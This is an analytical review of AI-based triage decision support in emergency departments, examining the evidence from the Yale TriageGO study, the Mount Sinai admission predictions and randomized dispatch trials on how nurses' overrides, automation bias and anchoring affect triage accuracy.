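The three northeastern departments belong to Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, according to Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025). Radiometer, a sister company of Beckman Coulter, now sells the tool. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues, 2025) compared 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced TriageGO.

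The tool's maker funded the study, and Hinson is entitled to royalties from the technology. Taylor has also reported research funding from Beckman Coulter.

The triage levels changed a great deal. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* reports the counts below for levels 3 to 5, and the high-acuity row is the totals minus those counts.

| Final level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High acuity (1 and 2) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
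| Middle (3) | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Low acuity (4 and 5) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses assigned almost exactly the same number of people to levels 1 and 2 in both periods, although the departments had 7,840 more visits in the second. They assigned fewer people to level 3 and more to levels 4 and 5.

Taylor and colleagues then checked the triage levels nurses had given patients who later had a critical care outcome. Nurses placed 78.8% of these patients at level 1 or 2 before the tool was introduced and 83.1% afterwards. The share they placed too low fell from 21.2% to 16.9%, a reduction of about a fifth.

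The study's best result is that nurses caught more critically ill patients while calling a smaller share of all patients urgent. But they still initially assigned about one in six critical care patients to level 3, 4 or 5.

Emergency surgery showed no detectable change, although it is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

The larger low-acuity group seems to have been fairly safe, since fewer than 4% of patients at levels 4 and 5 were later hospitalized. But 4% of 32,300 would be about 1,300 people in six months, and an admission rate can't show whether waiting in a low-acuity line harmed any of them.

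The mix of patients at each level also changed. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that the high-acuity group had more older patients and the low-acuity group had more young ones. Chest pain became more common in the low-acuity group, and shortness of breath in the high-acuity group. One would expect this from a tool that sends a healthy 20-year-old with chest pain to level 4.

Taylor and colleagues included deaths in hospital in the critical care outcome, which they used to judge whether the triage level had been right. They didn't test whether fewer patients died or otherwise study what happened to patients after they left the emergency department.

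### Shorter stays, and other reasons for them

*What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that after the change, patients reached their first treatment area sooner and left the department as much as 82 minutes earlier on average. The largest reported gain was for high-acuity patients going to critical care, who got there more than two hours faster.

The gain for a typical patient was much smaller. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* reports that the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

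Long stays shortened the most. Before the tool, a quarter of patients stayed more than 554 minutes, and afterward that cutoff fell to 496. The cutoff for the shortest quarter of stays fell only from 182 minutes to 173. Better triage of very sick patients could produce this pattern, but so could more free inpatient beds, because patients waiting for one have some of the longest stays.

That second possibility is hard to dismiss because at least two of the three departments may have compared a winter without the tool to a summer with it. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023. If those were the first and last start dates, the first department's "before" period ran from late November to mid-May, and the last department's from early October to early April. Both "after" periods ran through the summer and into the autumn.

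Statistical adjustment can't do much about this, because almost all the winter visits at those two departments came before the tool. A full year of data from both before and after its introduction would have been better. *What if AI ran ER triage?* lists seasonal trends among the study's limitations.

The rise in visits has a similar problem. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* counts 81,464 visits before and 89,259 after, an increase of 9.6%, excluding the roughly 2% of patients who left before a decision on their care. Levin and the other researchers treat this increase as extra capacity that the tool created. But after adjustment, they attribute only a 5% shorter stay to the tool, which makes room for 5% more visits in their own model of a crowded department. Almost half of the increase needs another explanation, such as patients returning to hospitals after the worst of the pandemic.

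This affects the financial results, which depend on the extra visits. Levin and colleagues estimate that the departments' operating margin (revenue minus costs) rose by $12.6 million over the six months, assuming that most of a hospital's costs stay fixed when more patients come. Under the same model, a 5% gain in efficiency is worth about $66 a visit, or roughly $5.6 million in total. If costs instead rise in step with the number of visits, they estimate the whole increase in margin at only $0.9 million. They acknowledge that any unmeasured confounding in the original study would carry over into their figures. Danaher funded this analysis too.

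The share of patients who left before a decision on their care fell from 2.3% to 2.2%. Fewer patients usually leave when waits are shorter, so this change is more consistent with a modest improvement than a large one.

### What the researchers found about agreement

The screen prompted nurses to record whether they agreed with each recommendation, so Taylor and colleagues could sort nurses by how often they agreed. They then compared nurses with high agreement rates, those with low rates, and the tool's recommendations alone.

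High-agreement nurses generally did better than the tool alone. Low-agreement nurses "universally performed worse than the AI alone", according to the paper as quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?* Nurses who agreed more often were also better at recognizing patients who needed urgent care. The press account doesn't give the cut-off between the groups, the number of nurses in each, or their scores. The cut-off matters because a gap between the tenth of nurses who agreed most and the tenth who agreed least would be much less surprising than the same gap between two halves of the staff.

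Comparing nurses with the tool on the same patients isolates the effect of overrides, which comparing nurses with each other does not. When a nurse accepts a recommendation, the nurse's level and the tool's level are identical, so any difference in their scores must come from the overrides.

Suppose 500 critical care patients arrive on the shifts of each group, and the tool recommends level 1 or 2 for 400 of them, or 80%:

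| Invented example | Moved up to level 1 or 2 | Moved down from level 1 or 2 | Final number at level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-agreement nurses | 25 | 5 | 420 (84%) |
| Low-agreement nurses | 25 | 60 | 365 (73%) |

Both groups moved up 25 patients whom the tool had placed too low. The low-agreement nurses more than cancelled their advantage by moving down 60 patients who turned out to be critically ill. A proper comparison would also have to count the healthy patients whom nurses moved up, since otherwise a nurse could score 100% by rating every patient urgent.

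If Taylor and colleagues scored the tool on each group's own patients, then low-agreement nurses would have done better on these measures by accepting every recommendation, whatever their reasons for disagreeing. Their scores would have risen only to the tool's score, and high-agreement nurses would have done worse under the same policy.

### Following the tool, or being a good nurse

Taylor and colleagues caution that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the clinical decision support tool), so the study doesn't show that agreeing more often makes someone a better nurse.

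A simple model shows how strong this objection is. Suppose nurses only have to decide whether each patient is high acuity, the tool is right 80% of the time, and nurses' own mistakes are independent of the tool's. Nurses A and B both ignore the recommendation, but A is more skilled than B. Nurses C and D would each be right 65% of the time alone, but C accepts the recommendation without thinking for 90% of patients and D does so for 30%.

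| Nurse | Right without the tool | Accepts without thinking | Agreement with the tool | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0% | 71% | 85% |
| B | 65% | 0% | 59% | 65% |
| C | 65% | 90% | 96% | 78.5% |
| D | 65% | 30% | 71% | 69.5% |

Nurse A agrees with the tool more often than nurse B does only because two assessors who are usually right will usually match. A is also more accurate than the tool, and B is less accurate. This example produces the pattern Taylor and colleagues found, even though the tool did not influence either nurse.

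Following the tool helps nurse C, who ends up well ahead of D but still slightly behind the tool. A nurse who gains only by copying the tool can at best tie with it, by copying every recommendation. So if the researchers scored the nurses and the tool on the same patients, copying can't fully explain the high-agreement group's results, and those nurses must also have known something about when the tool was wrong.

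Both explanations can be true. A skilled nurse might accept a recommendation that corrects an oversight and reject one that doesn't account for how ill a patient looks. That nurse would triage more accurately than the tool, and more accurately than before the tool arrived.

Differences between patients could produce the pattern too. The software uses a separate model for each site and may work better at some sites. Suppose it catches 90% of critical care patients at one department and 70% at another of the same size, for an average of 80%. Nurses at the first department would have good reason to agree with it more. If overrides at both departments made no difference, nurses would catch 90% of these patients at the first and 70% at the second. Compared with the tool's 80% average, the nurses who agreed more would appear to do better than the tool, and the others worse. Comparing each nurse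 with the tool on that nurse's own patients would remove this error.

Shifts could matter for similar reasons. A nurse who works mostly nights may see more intoxicated or confused patients, whose complaints and histories are harder to enter correctly. For these patients, the tool's recommendations might be less useful and the nurse's judgment less reliable.

Some low-agreement nurses may also still have been triaging by resources, as in ESI, rather than by risk. The researchers judged all nurses by the three outcomes the tool predicts, so a nurse who correctly moved a patient in anaphylaxis up to level 1 would get no credit if the patient recovered and went home.

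Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping human decision-making is "critical". The results for the high-agreement nurses support this, since replacing their decisions with the tool's would have made triage worse, but the results for the low-agreement nurses don't on the outcomes the study measured. Whether a department gains from overrides depends on how many of its nurses are in each group and how many patients they see.

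### How to separate the explanations

The most useful analysis would look at how the same nurses performed before the tool arrived. The Yale departments had 180 days of triage levels that nurses had assigned without a recommendation, and many of the same nurses presumably worked in both periods. If the high-agreement nurses did better because they were more skilled, they should already have been better before the tool arrived. If they did better because they followed the tool, the two groups should have started out about equal, and the high-agreement nurses should have improved more.

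With invented figures for the share of critical care patients placed at level 1 or 2, the two results might look like this:

| | High-agreement nurses, before and after | Low-agreement nurses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skill explains the gap | 84% to 86% | 74% to 76% |
| Following the tool explains the gap | 79% to 86% | 79% to 80% |

In the second period, the gap is 10 percentage points in the first row and 6 in the second row. A study that measured only that period would make agreement appear to have a larger effect in the first row, where it had none.

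Researchers could also run the software on the earlier visits and calculate how often each nurse's decisions matched recommendations the nurse hadn't seen. This would show which nurses already assessed patients much as the tool does. The tool probably influenced nurses whose agreement rose sharply once the recommendations appeared, and their results before and after would be the most informative.

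Sorting the nurses by agreement rate on one set of visits and scoring them on another would help, because chance can create part of the link between agreement and score when both come from the same visits. A nurse who happens to override several correct recommendations in one month gets a lower agreement rate and a lower score from the same few patients.

None of this would completely rule out differences between nurses. Nurses willing to take advice from software may also learn faster from colleagues, and they might have improved anyway. A randomized trial would address this by showing the recommendation for some visits and hiding it for others, so that each nurse works both with and without it. Each nurse's skill would then be the same in both groups of visits, and random assignment would balance the patients and shifts.

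Such trials are feasible in triage. *Development and Validation of a Practical Machine-learning Triage Algorithm* describes a different tool, trained on 20,272 past visits, that also explains its recommendations to triage staff in writing. Its developers then ran a prospective randomized study of emergency patients.

Even in a trial that switched the recommendation on and off, nurses could learn from the tool. A nurse who has seen it move many older patients up to level 2 may start doing the same when the recommendation is off, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. Randomizing whole departments to start at different times would avoid most of this problem and keep winter from falling mainly on one side of the comparison. But every nurse in a department would then get the tool at the same time, so researchers would again need each nurse's earlier record to separate the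 nurse's skill from the tool's influence.

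## Whether nurse and model together do better than either alone

A department with a triage tool can use the tool's acuity levels unchanged, switch the tool off, or let nurses see its recommendations and override them. The third option makes sense only if the nurses' final levels are better than both the tool's recommendations and the levels nurses would have chosen alone.

### The visits where they differ

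Only overrides can make the final levels more or less accurate than the tool's. In each override the nurse is right, the tool is right, or neither is, so:

change in accuracy = override rate × (share of overrides where the nurse is right − share where the tool is right)

Suppose nurses override 150 of 1,000 recommendations, and that the nurse is right in 75 of these visits, the tool in 45, and neither in 30. The overrides then produce 30 more correct acuity ratings than accepting every recommendation would, which raises accuracy by 3 percentage points.

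Overrides can improve accuracy even when nurses are wrong in most of them, as long as the tool would have been wrong more often. For example, accuracy would rise if nurses were right in 40% of overridden visits and the tool in 35%. The tool's overall accuracy doesn't show whether overrides help, because nurses who choose well override it mainly where it fails. A tool that is right in 80% of all visits could be right in only 30% of the overridden ones.

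To check the other condition, that the final levels are better than the nurses' own, researchers need the level each nurse chose before seeing the recommendation. In the invented figures below, that first level differed from the tool's in 300 visits. Nurses kept their own level in 150 of these visits (the overrides above) and switched to the tool's in the other 150.

| | Visits | Nurse's first level right | Tool right | Final level right |
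|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level matched the tool's | 700 | 665 | 665 | 665 |
| Differed, nurse kept own level | 150 | 75 | 45 | 75 |
| Differed, nurse switched | 150 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 800 | 830 |

Here the nurse and the tool together are right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the tool alone and 77% for the nurse alone. The gain comes entirely from nurses having some sense of when to trust the tool. Nurses who always knew whether to trust the tool or their own judgment would be right 90.5% of the time.

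No published study of e-triage or KATE reports the numbers needed to fill in this table. The Canadian outcomes suggest nurses' changes to rule-based levels helped on average. The Yale comparison suggests overrides helped for some nurses and hurt for others.

### When a missed patient counts for more

Accuracy counts all wrong acuity levels equally, but leaving a critically ill patient in the waiting room is much worse than seeing a healthy one too soon. The arithmetic is simpler if we assume that every wrong level in the 150 overrides is either a missed critical patient or a needless upgrade, and ignore the 30 visits where nurse and tool were both wrong.

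| Invented example | Needless upgrades | Missed critical patients | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that nurses corrected | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| New errors that nurses made | 39 | 6 | 45 |

Accuracy still rises by 3 points, but the overrides that prevented 33 needless upgrades also caused three more patients to be missed. If missing one patient is as bad as 11 needless upgrades, the benefit and harm cancel out. If it is as bad as 20, the overrides did net harm equal to 27 needless upgrades.

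The reverse can happen with cautious nurses. If we swap the two rows, nurses correct 39 needless upgrades and six misses but add 72 needless upgrades and three misses. Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, but the overrides are still worthwhile if one missed patient is worse than 11 needless upgrades.

In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) modeled a switch from conventional to AI-assisted triage. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Even the worst combination of those figures is ten extra false alarms for each missed case avoided. The estimates are rough because they depend on assumed illness rates and cut-offs, and they don't separate the nurse's contribution from the software's.

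### The Mount Sinai comparison

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the largest direct comparison of nurses with a model, found that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve them. The researchers asked triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York to record, at the end of each adult's triage, whether they expected the hospital to admit the patient. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses took part and recorded answers for 46,912 visits. The researchers compared these answers with predictions from a model that combined XGBoost, the tree method KATE uses, with a language model that reads triage notes.

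| | Nurses | Model, "yes" at a risk of 30% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Share of admitted patients identified | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of other patients correctly ruled out | 85.7% | 88.9% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because most patients were not admitted. The hospitals admitted 9,123 of these patients, so predicting "no" every time would have been right in 80.6% of visits. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong et al., 2025), nurses at a community emergency department were 85.8% accurate but identified only 36.6% of admissions. The paper's figures imply that about 14% of those patients needed admission, so predicting "no" every time would have been about 86% accurate, slightly better than the nurses, without identifying any admissions.

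At Mount Sinai, the model correctly predicted roughly 540 more admissions than the nurses did, with about 1,200 fewer false alarms, so its advantage there doesn't depend on this quirk.

Nover and colleagues then combined the model's and nurses' predictions by vote. With its cut-off raised to 50%, the model was 86.7% accurate alone and 86.2% accurate when combined with the nurse's answer. They conclude that the nurses' predictions added no value.

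The voting rule may partly explain this result. The combined system predicted admission only if more than half of the votes were for it. If nurse and model had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could cancel an admission the model predicted but could not add one it had missed. At the 50% cut-off the model missed 4,986 of the 9,123 admissions, and these were the cases where a nurse's knowledge could have helped most.

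The model's inputs also included the ESI level the nurse had assigned and the note the nurse had typed, and the ESI level was one of its three strongest single predictors. The study therefore tested whether a nurse's yes or no adds anything to a model that already uses that nurse's assessment, so it is weak evidence that triage could do without the assessment.

The nurses' answers also weren't overrides. They were about admission rather than urgency, and the nurses gave them without seeing the model's output. The nurses also had to answer at every visit, even when they had no strong opinion, whereas a nurse overrides a level only after deciding that it is wrong. Confidence may matter a great deal. Nover and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses predicted admission less accurately than a simple score overall, but more accurately than the score when they felt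 sure.

In Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, Robbie Freeman, one of the study's senior authors, says the tool "isn't about replacing clinicians", but the paper itself raises the possibility that models alone are sufficient for predicting admissions. That may be true for planning beds, which was the study's purpose. Applying that conclusion to acuity levels would require a test in which nurses see the recommendation and can change it.

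### An early test in Beijing

In an early study, *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* (2021), Liu, Gao and colleagues showed triage nurses a model's advice at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, where triage has four levels. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to a resuscitation room, and patients at levels 3 and 4 wait. Liu, Gao and colleagues used 22,272 past visits to build and check a model that predicts which level 3 and 4 patients will end up in the resuscitation room within 24 hours, which they call life-threatening mis-triage.

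They then randomly assigned 30 of the 60 days from March 1 to April 29, 2020 to triage as usual and the other 30 to triage with the model. When the model flagged a patient, the nurse saw how much each factor, such as age or arrival by ambulance, had contributed to the risk. The nurse then called a supervising physician, who decided whether to move the patient to the resuscitation room.

| | Without the model | With the model |
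|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,839 | 7,936 |
| Life-threatening mis-triage | 110 (1.2%) | 72 (0.9%) |
| Calls from triage nurses to the physician | 1,836 | 2,283 |

The paper reports a 24.3% rise in calls, but there were fewer patients on the days with the model, so calls per patient rose by about 39%. That is roughly 24 extra calls for each case of mis-triage avoided, which seems worthwhile if the calls are short and the avoided cases were real emergencies.

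Chance could explain the result. The paper gives a p-value of 0.037, so a difference at least this large would turn up in about one in 27 such studies even if the model had no effect. Two more mis-triaged patients on the model's days would have raised the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treats all 16,775 patients as independent. The researchers randomized days, and patients who come on the same day share the same staff and crowding.

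The outcome measure also favors the model a little. A flagged patient whom the physician sent straight to the resuscitation room presumably no longer counted as mis-triaged, whether or not the patient needed to be there. Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for patients rated too low, and leave effects on deaths and illness to future studies.

The study doesn't give an override rate. Nurses were supposed to pass the model's flag on to a physician, but the paper doesn't report how often they failed to call or how often physicians disagreed with the model. Some of the benefit may have come from the calls themselves. Requiring nurses to call a physician about more patients, without using a model, might have caught some of the same people.

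### Later trials

Reviews disagree about how many randomized trials of AI-assisted triage exist. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, a review of reviews, lists an earlier review by Yi and colleagues as covering five randomized trials and two other prospective studies. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covers some of the same countries but describes its six studies as observational, cross-sectional or system development. Both seem to include the Beijing study, since the largest samples they list, 17,072 and 22,272, match its trial and its training data. Because the Beijing study randomized days, it can reasonably be classified as a randomized trial or not.

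The largest later study in an emergency department took place in Istanbul, where Boğa divided 18,000 adults equally among Infermedica's software, ESI and the Manchester system. Deaths in the department were much less common with the software. Nurses were told to use whichever system the study assigned, and the paper doesn't report whether they ever overrode the software's advice.

The deaths are hard to attribute to triage. By a common definition based on vital signs and symptoms, 20.0% of the Manchester group were at high risk, compared with 9.9% of the software group, so the groups may have differed from the start. Boğa describes the patients as randomized but also calls the study observational. The study excluded anyone who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, and these are among the patients for whom correct triage matters most.

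Better trials come from ambulance dispatch. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues took emergency calls in Denmark in which a model suspected a cardiac arrest and randomized whether the dispatcher got an alert. The alerts had no detectable effect, which the researchers attributed to dispatchers not acting on them.

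In a Swedish trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) counted how often dispatchers departed from a model's advice. They studied 1,245 occasions when two or more low-priority patients were waiting for one available ambulance. The software calculated every patient's risk, but only in a random half of cases did it show the dispatcher which patient ranked highest. The researchers checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the patient with the worst vital signs, measured by a standard score when the crew arrived.

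| | Ranking hidden | Ranking shown | If dispatchers had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance went to the model's top-ranked patient | 54.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Ambulance went to the sickest patient | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% |

The first row shows that seeing the model's ranking raised dispatchers' agreement with it by 27 percentage points above the level they reached independently. Dispatchers with the model did better than those without it, but apparently worse than the model would have done alone.

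Dispatchers departed from the model's ranking 19.1% of the time, and this lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Dividing 3.9 by 19.1 shows that, in the cases where they departed from it, the model's choice must have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

The dispatchers don't seem to have overridden the model much more often when it was less accurate. A colored marker showed whether the model's confidence was high. The model's top-ranked patient was the sickest 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it wasn't, but dispatchers followed the model almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%).

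These results are fragile. The trial ended before reaching its planned 1,500 cases, the main p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data could make the result nonsignificant. They also did not decide to estimate the effect of full compliance until after the trial. Dispatchers work by telephone and cannot see the patient, whereas seeing the patient gives a triage nurse the best reason to override.

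A trial in another field suggests the opposite, that people can be right to override a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a computed risk assessment for a random subset of cases. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 76% but didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it every time would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it. Whether overrides help seems to depend on the tool, the task and what the person can see, so neither trial can replace one on triage.

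### The missing experiment

No study cited here has randomized whether triage nurses see a recommended acuity level and then compared their decisions and their patients' outcomes. The Swedish design would adapt fairly easily to this question. At every visit, the nurse would enter a first level and the software would calculate a recommendation. The software would then show the recommendation at a random half of visits and prompt the nurse to confirm the first level at the rest, so that nurses had the same chance to reconsider in both groups. The nurse would then enter a final level, and the hospital would record the patient's outcome.

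This would fill in the whole first table in this section. The half with the recommendation hidden would show how often nurses and the tool agree independently, and the half with it shown would give the switch rate and the direction of each override. In both halves, the nurse's first level could be compared with the tool's on the same patients. Since committing to a first level might make nurses reluctant to change it, a third group could see the recommendation at the start, as nurses do with e-triage.

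It is hard to judge whether a patient got the right triage level because researchers have no standard criteria for acuity, as Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a plan for a study that evaluates triage in real time. Outcomes are also incomplete evidence because of what Ben-Michael and colleagues call the selective labels problem. If a nurse gives a patient a more urgent level and the patient does well, nobody can tell whether the patient would have got worse in the waiting room.

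Randomization gets around much of this. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients:

| Invented example | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Placed at level 1 or 2 | 250 | 240 |
| Made to wait | 750 | 760 |
| Got worse while waiting | 20 | 12 |

Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of patients who would get worse if they had to wait. Per 1,000 visits, eight fewer of these patients got worse in the second group, so nurses there must have upgraded eight more of them. Those nurses upgraded ten fewer patients in total, so they made 18 fewer needless upgrades, and 26 fewer errors overall. This calculation doesn't require knowing which of the upgraded patients needed it.

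Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison works for a person with and without the tool. For the tool alone, they can generally give only a range, because when a nurse moves up a patient whom the tool would have made wait, nobody observes what would have happened had the patient waited. Their method also assumes that the recommendation affects patients only through the nurse's decision. A physician who saw the tool's recommended level on the chart and acted on it would break that assumption, so the hospital would have to show the level only to the nurse.

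Spangler and colleagues found no improvement in the hidden group over nearly four years, which suggests that dispatchers didn't learn from the tool. But those dispatchers used it only occasionally, while a triage nurse could see it dozens of times in a shift.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. At Yale, the share of critical care patients placed at level 1 or 2 rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large, a two-group trial would need about 1,300 critical care patients in each group. If 2% of visits end in critical care, the trial would need about 130,000 visits in total, which the three Yale departments would take between eight and nine months to see.

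## Why nurses change a recommendation or accept a wrong one

The triage nurse can see and question the patient, while the software uses the hospital's records. Nurses therefore have good reasons to override some recommendations and accept others. But they can also override a correct recommendation out of habit, or accept a wrong one because they are busy, unsure or worried about blame.

### What the nurse can observe

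E-triage's inputs don't include how the patient looks, moves or speaks, so Henry thought nurses at Johns Hopkins needed to be able to change the acuity level it recommended. A patient who is grey, sweating and unable to sit still can have the same pulse and blood pressure as one who is calmly reading a phone.

Nurses also judge urgency from a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes interviews with primary care nurses in Sweden who lost this ability, which the interviewers called the "clinical ear", when they switched to text-based triage.

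Experienced nurses may rely on such signs more than new ones do. For *Assessments under pressure*, Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025) interviewed 11 nurses with triage experience in the UK and found that they moved from structured to intuitive decisions as they gained experience. Nurses can find it hard to enter a written reason for an override based on intuition, even when the intuition is right.

The best evidence that these observations improve triage comes from the Taiwanese study, where nurses were right, on average, to lower the triage levels of injured children who looked well despite abnormal vital signs. The software in that study applied fixed rules, but e-triage can't detect that a toddler is frightened either.

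The gap between what the nurse knows and what the model has is smaller with KATE, which takes the nurse's typed notes as input. KATE may be able to use a description such as "grey and sweaty", but only if the nurse has time to type it.

### What the record adds

In *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System*, Levin said e-triage searches the patient's whole history, including past surgery, which nurses rarely have time to read. The 2026 description of the tool lists only active medical problems, but even those can change a patient's triage level. For example, a tired or confused patient with a fever may not mention the chemotherapy that makes them a level 2 under ESI.

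A nurse who disagrees with the tool therefore needs to work out whether the recommendation or their own judgment leaves out relevant information. E-triage's written explanation can help, because it may include a diagnosis the nurse didn't know about, which would be a good reason to reconsider. A nurse who has noticed something that isn't among the tool's inputs has a good reason to override it.

Suppose e-triage estimates a 70-year-old's risk of needing critical care at 3% and recommends level 3, because the risk is below the invented 5% cut-off for level 2 used earlier. The nurse sees that the patient is grey and sweating. If this appearance is four times as common among patients who go on to need critical care as among those who don't, the odds rise from 3:97 to 12:97. That is a risk of 11%, so the patient should be a level 2.

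If the nurse instead moves the patient up because of age, the nurse is counting age twice. The 3% estimate already includes it, so the risk is still 3%. Sweating could also be partly double counted if patients who sweat tend to have a fast pulse. An override is most likely to help when the nurse's reason is largely unrelated to the information the tool used.

### What nurses say about the tools

Nurses at Johns Hopkins were wary of e-triage at first. Henry, the department's triage coordinator, said that becoming a triage nurse there was a sign of great clinical skill, and that the nurses worried the software would make them unnecessary. "I was very resistant to starting this, and I love it now," she said. She may not be typical, given her role and that she was speaking in an article about a successful launch.

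Nurses in Shanghai were more concerned about responsibility. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with 18 emergency nurses at two hospitals, 10 of whom had used triage software. One said the problem was less a lack of trust than not knowing the software's "judgment logic". Another asked who would be responsible if a nurse followed the system strictly and a patient's care was delayed. A third recalled that so many windows popped up while she or he was entering one patient's information that five or six people were waiting by the end.

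That last complaint is about workload, which can push nurses toward either accepting or overriding a recommendation. A slow or cluttered screen makes the software annoying to use, but it also makes accepting the recommendation more attractive if overriding takes extra clicks.

The researchers think that junior nurses may follow the software in complicated cases because they lack experience, while senior nurses may hesitate to change the level it recommends because they fear a dispute afterwards. If so, both groups would accept wrong levels. But this is the researchers' interpretation, and they didn't observe any triage decisions. Head nurses helped recruit the participants, so the participants may have been careful about what they said.

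A larger survey measured some of these attitudes. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, analyzed answers from 162 of the 196 eligible triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals. The nurses had all used the same software for at least three months. It recommends one of four levels based on ESI, and the nurse can accept or override the recommendation.

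Nurses viewed the software more favorably if it suited their work, if they understood the reasons for its recommendations, and if they felt safe using, questioning or overriding it without blame. The association with attitude was 0.48 for suiting their work, 0.39 for understanding the reasons and 0.40 for feeling safe, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The association between attitude and the intention to keep using the software was 0.63.

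Fear of errors and legal trouble (perceived risk) mattered less than the interviews suggest. Jiang and colleagues report that it may slightly weaken the link between liking the software and planning to use it, but the margin of error includes no effect. In their data, perceived risk also had almost no direct correlation with intention to use the software (about 0.06) or with feeling safe from blame (0.05). A nurse who trusts colleagues not to blame anyone may therefore still worry about a lawsuit, and a promise not to punish overrides would address only the fear of blame.

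The survey can't show whether any of these attitudes changed a triage level. A nurse who feels free to override the software may like it more for that reason, and may also override it more often. Another nurse may intend to keep using it because accepting its recommendations is quick. Both would score high on intention to use it, but their override rates could be very different. Because the survey was anonymous, the hospitals would need to run it again to link each nurse's answers to their recorded decisions.

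### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it. A nurse might think a patient is a level 2, see that the tool recommends a 3, and assume the software is more likely to be right. Or the nurse might see the 3 first and never look for the signs that would have suggested a 2. A nurse at a crowded triage desk can face complex tasks, a heavy mental workload and advice that takes effort to check. Reviews cited in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* identify these as the main influences on over-reliance.

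Nurses may also rely on software most when they are unsure which acuity level to assign. In *Nurses' experiences of using a computer‐based triage decision support system*, 14 triage nurses at a university hospital described help with a dilemma as one of the system's benefits. Seeking a second opinion is sensible in this situation, but a nurse who can't choose between levels 2 and 3 is also the least able to notice a wrong recommendation.

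Anchoring means staying too close to a first impression or number. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* (Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who first sees a patient as stable and then chooses too low an acuity, even after signs of higher risk appear. This can happen without software, but when e-triage shows its level first, that number can become the anchor.

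Suppose a nurse triaging alone would correctly choose level 2, but the tool recommends 4. Automation bias would lead the nurse to accept the 4, whereas a nurse affected by anchoring would know that 4 is wrong but adjust only to 3. The hospital would record that change as an upward override, which looks like a correction of the software, even though the patient is still under-triaged, partly because of the software. If the tool had recommended 3, anchoring could have kept the nurse from overriding it at all.

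Showing the recommendation after the nurse has chosen a level, as KATE does, should reduce anchoring on the software's number. But the nurse's first choice then becomes the anchor, and a nurse who chose 3 too quickly may dismiss a correct 2. Nurses make such errors without software too. In a 2023 study summarized by the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, 208 emergency nurses chose the response free of cognitive bias only 51% of the time in a scenario about a patient at the highest severity level.

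Researchers can measure automation bias the same way they measure the switch rate, by comparing judgments made before and after the advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) counts only cases in which a participant answered correctly alone, saw wrong advice, and then changed to a wrong answer. This strict definition leaves out people who would have been right but stopped thinking once the advice appeared, since they never record a first answer in normal work.

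### What clinicians do with wrong advice

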